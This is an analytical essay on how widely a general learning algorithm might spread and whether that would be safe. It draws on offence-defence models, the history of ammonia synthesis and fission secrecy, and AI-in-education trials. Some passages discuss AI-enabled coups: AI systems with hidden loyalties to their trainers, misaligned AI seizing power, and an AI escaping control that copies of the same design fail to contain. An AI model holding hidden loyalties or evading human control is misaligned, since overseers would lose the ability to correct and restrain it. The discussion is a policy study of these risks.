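The usual reply is that wide access also creates more defenders. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI" (quoted in Bostrom, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, 2017).

How much having more holders helps depends on whether one holder can stop another. Suppose every other holder has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of noticing and stopping a given attack. With 10,000 holders, about 90% of attacks succeed, but with a million, only about one in 22,000 does.

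| Holders | Yearly risk if nobody can stop an attack | Yearly risk if other holders might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.005% |

In the last column, spreading the algorithm to 100,000 people makes the world more dangerous, but spreading it to a million makes the world nearly as safe as when ten people had it. Safety recovers only if a single bystander can stop an attack. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can report it, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. But in Bostrom's world of easy bombs, owning a bomb doesn't let a bystander protect a city from someone else's.

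The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Older definitions often treat it as a fixed ratio, so if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, then $6 million should overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. They find that in several kinds of conflict, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

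Their model of software attacks shows why. A program has ten flaws, and both sides look for them. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. If each side finds *x* flaws at random, the average number the attacker can use is

*x* × (10 − *x*) / 10

If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, there is an 80% chance that the defender has missed any given flaw the attacker found, so the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. This rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help the attacker at first, but eventually leave no flaws that the defender has missed. In their War on the Rocks article, they expect the defender to discover every flaw in the long run.

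Land wars can follow the same pattern. The Maginot Line, a chain of French fortifications, stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of its cost, and in 1940 Germany went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that if both countries had been given twice the resources, France might have done noticeably better, because it could have closed the gap.

They list four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be safe. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find a gap. And the attack as a whole must succeed if, and only if, it succeeds at one or more points.

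Missile attacks on a ship probably don't meet the second condition. If each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time, two of ten missiles get through. If both sides fire 100 times as many, 200 get through. The ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. In this case, more investment by both sides helps only the attacker.

The software model also simplifies. It assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, but in practice defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automated searching unclear.

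A general learning algorithm would make both attackers and defenders more capable in many fields at once, and the balance between them could differ in each. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* suggests that attackers will probably have the advantage in some fields unless people put general protections in place. It also describes the opposing view of the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who argues that attack and defence both improved greatly in computing and biology over the past century without the balance shifting much, and that AI may have the same result. But defenders who do well in most fields could still suffer a catastrophe in another, so experiments that measure what attackers gain from AI are more informative when they cover one field at a time.

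### Many learners with different aims

A world with many holders could go wrong even if none of them wanted to cause harm. In *Pedro Domingos's The Master Algorithm*, a mostly favourable review, Jason Collins (2017) complains that Domingos gives little thought to what happens when people have different algorithms, objectives and data, and so in effect different beliefs, or to how these algorithms would interact at high speed. According to Collins, Domingos expects the Master Algorithm to make stock-market crashes fewer and smaller, and thinks that people's personal algorithms will make life happier and more productive as they interact.

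Programs that are sensible individually can do damage together. Suppose 100 investment funds use programs that sell when prices fall, to limit losses. The first sells when the price is down 1%, the second at 1.1%, the third at 1.2%, and so on. Each sale lowers the price by another 0.1%. An initial fall of 1% then triggers all 100 sales, and the price ends up 11% lower. Bostrom cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which US share prices plunged suddenly, as evidence that even very simple algorithms can cause failures when they interact.

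As with the tomato harvester, suppressing bad uses would not prevent this harm. The funds would need common rules, such as a pause in trading after a sharp fall, and somebody with the authority to enforce them.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes a much larger version of this problem. A new technology saves each user a small share of their income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's people use it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many. If people became more public-spirited and it took a saving of 2% to tempt them, that would prevent the disaster only if the technology saved them between 1% and 2%.

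Collins does not show that such conflicts would outweigh the benefits. People with different aims and beliefs often trade, and usually both sides gain. But Domingos needs a reason to think the same would be true of learning algorithms that act faster than people can intervene.

Some people hope that if there were many AI systems and one escaped control, the others could contain it. Bostrom is doubtful, because systems built from the same published design might all have the same flaw, in which case having more of them would provide no extra protection.

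### A single holder

Bostrom's remedy for dangers that any individual could cause is policing good enough to stop almost every attack before it happens. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI programs monitor the recordings and alert officials to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He barely discusses the drawbacks, which he says are already well known. One is that whoever ran the system would have enormous power over everyone else.

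A sole holder of the algorithm could become powerful without any such system. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, explain how in their 2025 report "AI-Enabled Coups". They start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help. A president who ignores an election result still needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. AI could remove this need in stages:

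1. One company or government project gets far ahead of the others, perhaps because its AI systems do much of the research for the next generation. Its leaders then have abilities in planning, persuasion and cyber operations that no outside body can match.
2. The leaders can set many copies of the system to work without telling most of their staff, so boards, regulators and legislators don't know what to ask about.
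3. Government departments and armed forces replace people with AI systems, which are cheaper and often better at the work. Some of these systems may openly obey the head of the institution. Others may have a hidden loyalty to whoever trained them.
4. A leader defies a court or cancels an election. The institutions that should resist now depend on systems that follow the leader's orders.

The number of people needed for a secret coup matters in much the same way as the number of holders did earlier. One honest participant can be enough to prevent the coup, just as one malicious holder among many can be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that none of them does is about 0.004%. If AI reduces the number to ten, the chance rises to about 90%. Like the earlier example, this one assumes that people decide independently,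 but in real coups people often go along because they see others doing so.

The scenario Davidson and colleagues describe has not been observed, and every stage of it could fail. Rivals might catch up, or legislators might refuse to let machines replace soldiers. The third stage requires systems much more capable and trusted than anything a discoverer would have at first. So having the algorithm would not be enough, but a long period of sole control over it could be.

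In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argued that such a coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control those systems. If this is right, the dangers of a human coup and a loss of control to AI partly overlap, and people should not accept a higher risk of one to avoid the other.

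Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems. The last proposal would add only a few holders. If each holder poses a one-in-a-million risk per year, ten pose a combined yearly risk of 0.001%, and each could expose or resist the other nine. A small group of independent holders therefore looks much safer than one holder or a million, as long as they are not rivals with a reason to strike first.

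### Publication and secrecy

How many people hold the algorithm would depend heavily on whether its discoverers publish it. AI safety researchers were already divided over openness when *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described the debate. Many people feared concentrating the power to build a general AI and choose its values.

Bostrom accepts that publication makes it less likely that a small group would keep all the benefits, but he worries more about its effect on competition. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be closer together. Suppose a system needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead could do it only by letting a less careful rival overtake it. A developer also needs a big enough lead to accept safety measures that make its system slower.

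Openness also has safety advantages. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, so outside critics may improve safety research more than they improve performance. Bostrom therefore favours openness about safety methods and developers' goals. He also expects open science to do more good than harm in the near term. But he thinks publishing code and scientific results close to the arrival of superintelligence would probably be harmful overall from the perspective of someone whose priority is reducing existential risk.

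A laboratory could try to gain the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing now and stopping later. Bostrom points out that its openness now would then not guarantee that it will share the benefits of the most advanced systems. People who support openness because they fear a monopoly would be right not to rely on that openness.

Secrecy may not last anyway. It is hard to persuade other researchers to stop publishing without explaining why, and the explanation spreads the dangerous idea. Physicists faced this problem with nuclear fission in the 1930s. Even if nobody talks, others can make the same discovery. If five other groups each have a 10% chance of finding the algorithm in a given year, there is a 41% chance that at least one will find it within a year and a 79% chance within three years. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best. A delay of a few years could still be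 valuable if people used it to prepare.

### How much computing it needs

Publishing the algorithm would give people its description but not the chips to run it. The table shows who would probably hold it in each case.

| | Needs a great deal of computing | Needs little computing |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | One large company or state | The discoverers, however small their group |
| Published | Rich companies and states | Almost anyone |

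If the algorithm is expensive to run, publishing it may result in a small number of independent holders, which seems safest. But those holders would be organisations that are already rich and powerful. Bostrom notes that computing power is spread over many countries and that governments can control it to some extent. He thinks a small group is more likely to make a decisive discovery alone than to gain control of most of the world's computing power.

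If the algorithm needs little computing power, as Byrnes expects, publishing it would let almost anyone use it, while keeping it secret could give a few people in a small laboratory an advantage over governments.

If computing keeps getting cheaper, the world could first face the danger of a few people holding the algorithm, and later the danger of many holding it. By the time many hold it, the leading developers would have much stronger systems, which could help with defence. People's safety would then depend on whether a stronger defender can reliably stop a weaker attacker, which is plausible for software flaws but much less certain for an engineered disease.

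Developers could also let people use a system without holding it. Bostrom makes a similar proposal for DNA synthesis, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own machines. If companies offered the algorithm in the same way, millions of people could benefit while the companies refused dangerous requests. Only those few companies would hold the algorithm, and somebody would have to monitor them.

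### Protective technologies first

Bostrom proposes slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He calls this differential technological development. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of invention still matters.

Suppose a weapon will arrive in five years and the defence against it in eight, and that the world has a 10% chance of disaster in each year between them. The total risk is 27%. If researchers delay the weapon by one year and bring the defence forward by one year, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk falls to 10%. Protective work includes faster detection of disease outbreaks and better ways to find secret weapons programmes.

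To follow this advice, people have to know which technologies are dangerous before anyone develops them. In the urn model, nobody can predict a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom suggests imagining that the balls also have different textures, which give some clue to their colour. Such clues work reasonably well for a new method of enriching uranium, but a general learning algorithm offers few of them because it could help with almost anything.

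*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* makes the more basic objection that a technology has no fixed tendency to help attackers or defenders, because its effect depends on strategy and politics. Even anti-missile systems, which sound purely defensive, could provoke an attack. If one nuclear power could shoot down all of its rival's missiles, it could attack without fearing retaliation, so the rival might strike before the system was ready. The post therefore credits statecraft rather than innovation for peace. It accepts that some protective work on AI and especially biotechnology is very promising if done carefully.

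A small shift towards defence could even make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less damaging. The states do worst in between, where they have to spend heavily on weapons and any war is large. This result concerns wars between two states, so it may not apply to a lone attacker with an engineered disease, whom a stronger army would not deter.

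These objections are weaker against protections that nobody can easily use to support an attack. Detecting infections early in a hospital, or fixing flaws in a power station's software, does little to help the owner attack anyone. People can also build such protections with existing AI, without waiting for a general learning algorithm. But Bostrom warns that the principle offers no lasting solution where a defence is much harder to develop than the attack. Better ventilation can slow the spread of a disease, but no known defence would protect a city from a nuclear bomb already hidden there.

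## What earlier dual-use discoveries did

Domingos argues that people restrain harmful uses of technology, and his evidence is that they live much better now than a hundred or a thousand years ago. They do live better, but that comparison combines the effects of every invention, law and medicine of the period, and some of the inventions may have made life worse. Single discoveries with both good and harmful uses are more comparable to a general learning algorithm.

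### Ammonia as food and as explosives

Crops need nitrogen. It makes up 78% of the air, but in a form that most plants can't use. In 1908, the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent on a way to make it usable. When nitrogen and hydrogen pass over iron at high temperature and pressure, they combine to form ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Carl Bosch scaled up Fritz Haber's method of making ammonia for industrial use. Factories can turn the ammonia into fertiliser or into explosives such as TNT, and Haber wanted it used for both.

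*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that the Haber-Bosch process made it possible to feed 48% of the world's population in 2008, and that it supported about four billion of the people born since 1908.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same share. They estimate that a hectare of farmland supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, and they assume that without extra nitrogen, other improvements would have raised productivity by 20%. A hectare would then have supported about 2.3 people, so 2.0 of the 4.3, or 47%, depended on the process. The 20% can't be checked, because nobody can observe a century of farming without the process. If better seeds, irrigation and machinery had raised productivity by 50% on their own, the share would be 34%.

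Published estimates of the share of the world's population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizer mostly fall between 40% and 50%, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017). These estimates are not all independent, since Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) takes its figures up to 2008 from a graph by Erisman et al. and then assumes that the share stayed at 48%. A separate estimate of 3.8 billion people in 2019 supports that assumption.

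Farmers had few good substitutes for synthetic fertiliser. Peas and beans add nitrogen to the soil, but in late nineteenth-century Western Europe they typically yielded less than half as much as cereals. Manure mostly recycles nitrogen that is already on the farm. Our World in Data argues that today's large supply of manure doesn't show what farmers could have done without synthetic fertiliser, because it comes partly from animals that eat grain grown with it.

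The harm is harder to count. Erisman et al. link the process to 100–150 million deaths in armed conflicts during the twentieth century, but the only source they cite for this is a website by Matthew White, who compiles historical death tolls. The blog post *casualties of war* (2007) reproduces White's 2001 breakdown. The table adds his categories one at a time.

| Deaths included | Running total |
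|---|---|
| Soldiers killed in war | 42 million |
| Civilians killed in war | 61 million |
| Genocide and tyranny | 144 million |
| Man-made famine | 188 million |

Only the total that includes genocide and tyranny falls within the 100–150 million range. White's genocide and tyranny category includes most deliberate killings of civilians in wartime, so some of its deaths belong in the count. But it also includes intentional famines, in which explosives played little part. The Polynational War Memorial's *a memorial for all wars* reaches about 80 million by adding up estimates for individual wars. *Deaths in Wars and Conflicts Between 1945 and 2000* gives 231 million for the century because it includes people whom governments allowed to die, for example through starvation.

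Even with an exact count of war deaths, we would not know how many the process caused, because armies killed enormous numbers of people before synthetic ammonia existed. The charity evaluator GiveWell found that the thirteenth and seventeenth centuries were probably at least as bloody as the twentieth, relative to population, though this depends on very imprecise estimates for a few atrocities.

The four billion lives far outnumber even the highest estimate of the process's war deaths, 150 million. But many of the four billion would never have been born without the extra food, and on a person-affecting view their existence may not count as a benefit. If only preventing early deaths counts, the process saved more lives than that estimate only if more than 150 million people, about 4% of the four billion, would otherwise have been born and then starved. That seems likely, but nobody has measured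 it.

Fertiliser also causes harm when farmers use it as intended. In 2005, agriculture used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen from the process, but people ate only 17 million tonnes in crops, dairy and meat. Much of the rest escapes into the environment. Erisman et al. report that about 40% of this lost nitrogen turns back into harmless nitrogen gas. The remainder can cause a series of harms, such as polluting the air, then changing which plants grow in a forest, then feeding algae in coastal waters. Making the ammonia also produces about 1% of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions, according to Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security*. However, higher yields reduce how much land farmers need.

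Haber foresaw that synthetic ammonia would be used to produce food and explosives, but not that it would cause pollution. Erisman et al. call it "questionable" how beneficial the consequences have been on balance. That seems too pessimistic if about half of humanity depends on the process for food, but it shows that even people who accept this huge benefit can doubt that the process has done more good than harm.

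Haber's own contribution also depends on when someone else would have made the discovery. The French chemist Henry Le Chatelier had tried the same reaction in 1901 and stopped after an explosion. During the First World War, a blockade cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre, its usual source of nitrogen for explosives, and Haber's process supplied the nitrogen instead. Erisman et al. think this may have prevented a swift Allied victory. If a rival had found the process ten years later, the war might have been shorter, and the delay would have caused little hunger at first because few people yet relied on synthetic fertiliser. So the process could be a great benefit overall even if discovering it in 1908 rather than 1918 did more harm than good.

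### Szilard's attempt to keep a secret

Nuclear fission was a dual-use discovery that some scientists tried to restrain before anyone had built a weapon. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium atom. If that atom releases two neutrons and each of them splits another atom, the number of splits doubles at every step. After 80 doublings, the number of splits reaches about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. This chain reaction can release enough energy to destroy a city.

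The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few countries. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the reaction was unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind.

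Szilard heard about uranium fission in New York in January 1939. When he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about it, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote tentatively to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French team. He said he was writing only because he might have to send a cable some weeks later, and that he hoped the precaution would prove unnecessary. When no cable came, the French assumed he had given up the idea. In March they published their finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

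Szilard and his friends then organised a pact. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. American and British physicists agreed, but Joliot refused. On 22 April, his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and led to official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

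Joliot had several reasons. He believed in open science, and like most physicists he thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. His team wanted credit for its work, partly to raise money for nuclear power. An inaccurate American news report had also convinced the French that the important facts were already public. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account, instead attributes his decision to a letter that an American journal received before all the Americans had joined the pact. Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the idea in principle, but that it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question.

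He was right that a single laboratory could ruin the pact, as his own did. But he and Fermi overestimated the competition. They believed that scientists everywhere were racing to detect the neutrons, when only the French and Columbia groups were doing that kind of experiment. People who say that a rival would soon discover a general learning algorithm anyway could be making the same mistake.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. A nuclear reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and Fermi and a student found that carbon would do. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the result. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and chose deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. A Princeton physicist had also unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb in a paper,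 and Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. By the summer, American physicists had set up a committee, without government involvement, to screen papers on fission.

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace, whose case study is the most careful one of the episode and is summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Scientists can therefore restrain a dangerous discovery, though in this case they needed a world war to persuade them.

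### A war that has not happened

The two fission bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. Fission also generates about a tenth of the world's electricity. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal. A full count would include accidents and the health effects of making and testing weapons, which the physics lecture *The Growing Danger of Nuclear Weapons* describes as continuing. Even so, fission may so far have saved more lives than it has taken.

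That count leaves out the main danger, nuclear war. In 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. By some accounts, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

By Kharecha and Hansen's figures, nuclear power saved about 47,000 lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 500 million people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of war each year is enough to cancel that benefit on average. Nobody knows the real chance. Even at 1% a year, the world would have had a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 1% and 0.01% were equally likely should, after those 80 years, still give the higher figure a probability of about 31%.

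Optimists can reply that nuclear weapons may have prevented wars by making leaders afraid to start them. Our World in Data's *War and Peace* reports that conflicts have killed fewer people in recent decades than in most of the twentieth century, despite a recent rise. Deterrence is one of many possible causes of the decline, and it would have to keep working for as long as the weapons exist.

Extinction raises an extra problem because nobody would be left to record it, so historians will always find that their species has survived, whether the risk was high or low. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in "Anthropic Shadow" (2010) that people who rely on the historical record will therefore underestimate the danger. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" (2024), arguing that being unable to observe one's own extinction does not bias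 estimates in this way. If he is right, long survival is still evidence of safety, but as the example of nuclear war shows, 80 years of it can be weak evidence.

Survivorship bias also affects the record, because the people killed in the two world wars, for example, can't say whether technology has been for the better. Those who say it has are comparing themselves with their ancestors, and they have inherited the gains without suffering most of the losses.

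### Steam, electricity and the people who waited

A general learning algorithm would probably be what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that is useful in many industries, keeps improving, and leads its users to make further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea in "General Purpose Technologies" (1995).

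The gains come slowly because they depend on further inventions. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, as the economic historian Paul David found in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). At first, factory owners replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor, which let owners build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

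Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory also suggests that the market alone would move too slowly. If a better motor would cost its maker $6 million to develop and be worth $10 million, but factory owners would keep half of that value, the maker would lose $1 million by developing it. Factory owners who don't expect better motors have less reason to redesign their factories.

In the ITIF interview, Domingos guessed that even if someone found a fairly simple learning algorithm within ten years, it might take a hundred years to spread. Software needs no new factory buildings, so it could spread faster than electricity, but companies would still have to reorganise their work around it.

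Workers can lose their livelihoods long before the broad gains arrive. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820 and roughly 40,000 in 1850, as power looms, many of them steam-driven, replaced them. In "Engels' Pause" (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, wages more than doubled and grew faster than output. Domingos's claim therefore holds well for the whole period, but a weaver who started work in 1800 would probably have died before most of the improvement.

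Military uses can arrive much sooner than most civilian benefits. Germany was making explosives from synthetic ammonia within a decade of Haber's patent, while most of the growth in fertiliser use came after 1950. The United States used an atomic bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and the first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid opened nine years after that. Wars sped up the military work in both cases. More generally, an army can use a weapon as soon as one factory makes it, while a broad rise in living standards requires millions of farmers or firms to change how they work. If a general learning algorithm followed this pattern, people might have to survive its worst uses before getting most of its benefits.

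### How people brought earlier harms under control

The best evidence for Domingos's view is that people have repeatedly reduced the harm from a technology, sometimes long after its discovery. Haber also directed Germany's first large chlorine gas attack, in 1915. A treaty banning chemical weapons took effect in 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the refrigerants and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they have since ended almost all production of them.

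Nuclear weapons have also spread less than people feared. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000.

Farmers have made some progress with nitrogen. According to Sustainability by Numbers' *Is the world approaching 'peak fertilizer'?*, global fertiliser use has almost stopped growing and is falling in many countries. Our World in Data argues that many countries could use less without producing less food. Pessimists have been badly wrong about food before. Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in 1968, but the world now feeds more than eight billion people, partly because of Haber's discovery.

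These cases show that what Domingos describes is real, but also that restraint can take decades. More than 80 years passed between Haber's gas attack and the treaty. Governments can also undo their progress. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, reports that the number of nuclear weapons is rising again for the first time since the Cold War, and *The Growing Danger of Nuclear Weapons* warns that states are abandoning arms-control agreements.

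Most of these successes also depended on physical things that inspectors could find and count. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States, so keeping the knowledge secret did not delay it for long. Since then, the scarcity of bomb-grade material has done more than secrecy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If a learning algorithm needed few chips, governments would have nothing comparable to guard and, much like Szilard, would be trying to stop people from sharing an idea.

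Earlier discoveries are an even worse guide to misalignment. Ammonia and uranium can cause accidents, but they have no aims and can't plan around the people who guard them. The institutions that restrained their misuse relied on inspections, fines, prison and the threat of retaliation, all designed for people. If a system built on a general learning algorithm could pursue its own aims, nobody knows how many of these methods would work on it.

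## Experiments on what people do with general-purpose AI

Nobody has discovered a general learning algorithm, so researchers can't test its effects directly. Today's general-purpose models are the closest substitute, because one model can tutor a child, write software and advise a biologist, and people choose what to do with it. Researchers can randomly choose who gets such a model and compare the results with those of people who don't.

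Today's AI models are an imperfect stand-in for a general learning algorithm. They learn mostly from human writing before anyone uses them, so experiments with them reveal little about a learner that keeps learning in use or never imitated people. Companies can also make many of these models refuse dangerous requests, which would be harder with a published algorithm. Finally, a trial gives AI to a few hundred or a few thousand people while the rest of the world stays the same, whereas a discovery could change what everyone can do.

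These trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. If 30% of people succeed with AI and 20% without, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Uplift depends on what the comparison group has instead, which might be a textbook, the internet or a second doctor. Education researchers usually report it in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely marks are spread. On an exam with an average of 60 and an SD of 10, a gain of 0.3 SD is three marks, enough to put an average student ahead of about 62% of the class.

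### A plain assistant and a tutor

The closest test of Domingos's claim is an experiment in which researchers kept the model the same and changed how people could use it. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 to students at a large high school in Turkey.

Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had just their textbooks and notes, some also had a plain chat assistant much like ChatGPT, and some had a tutor version of the same model. Teachers supplied correct solutions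 and common mistakes for the tutor's hidden instructions, which also directed it to give hints rather than answers.

| Help during practice | Practice mark (out of 100) | Exam mark without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Plain assistant | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor version | 65 | 32 |

The plain assistant raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. The tutor version raised practice marks by 127%, and its guardrails kept exam marks almost unchanged.

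When the researchers tested the plain assistant on the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, so it might have harmed students by teaching them mistakes. In the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on an exam problem when the assistant was often wrong about the matching practice problem. They found little sign of this for errors of reasoning, by far the most common kind, and concluded that students had mainly used the assistant as a crutch. However, the tutor version both had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences.

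The result supports the stronger form of Domingos's claim, since changing the rules for using the same technology changed the outcome. But the students with the plain assistant, who learned less, weren't misusing it. They wanted to finish their problems, and they did not think they had learned less. Students with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't.

### Later trials in education

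An ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Roughly half were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 SD higher than the others. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, although a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect.

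Students who asked the model to explain things kept most of their gain. Those who had it write for them got much better marks for the essay, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had AI. Only about six students used AI purely in this way, and they chose to, so the comparison is weak on its own. Contractor and Reyes also collected six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards hints or explanations. In four of them, this raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD.

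Two much larger university trials reached opposite results. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, invited instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, which had 7,200 students in all. They randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. The tools included practice tutors, coaches that answered questions with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Marks in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to large.

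*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant developed by the university to their courses. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. The estimated harm to grades was greater for students whose parents had not been to university. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university's provost had asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. This is the kind of restraint Domingos expects, and it came before the assistant was widely used.

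Li and colleagues attribute their better result to instructors, who know their students and mostly required them to attempt a problem before seeing an answer. This is plausible, but the trials also measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues used supervised exams, while the other trial used final grades, which can include coursework and participation.

A well-designed tutor can also fail because students ignore it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Khanmigo is an AI tutor that coaches students rather than giving them answers. Assigning students to the programme raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about as much as the same practice website does without AI. Nearly every student tried the tutor, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.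 The guardrails that made GPT-4 safer in Turkey may also make a tutor less attractive to students than a chatbot that just gives answers.

Human supervision is another possible safeguard. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British schools in which human tutors reviewed the messages that Google's LearnLM model drafted for pupils. The tutors approved the vast majority without edits. The trial was too short to show whether pupils learned more in the long run.

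Quick help from AI may also make people less willing to persist at difficult tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, 2026) reports a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. Participants given AI got better results while they had it, but without it they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

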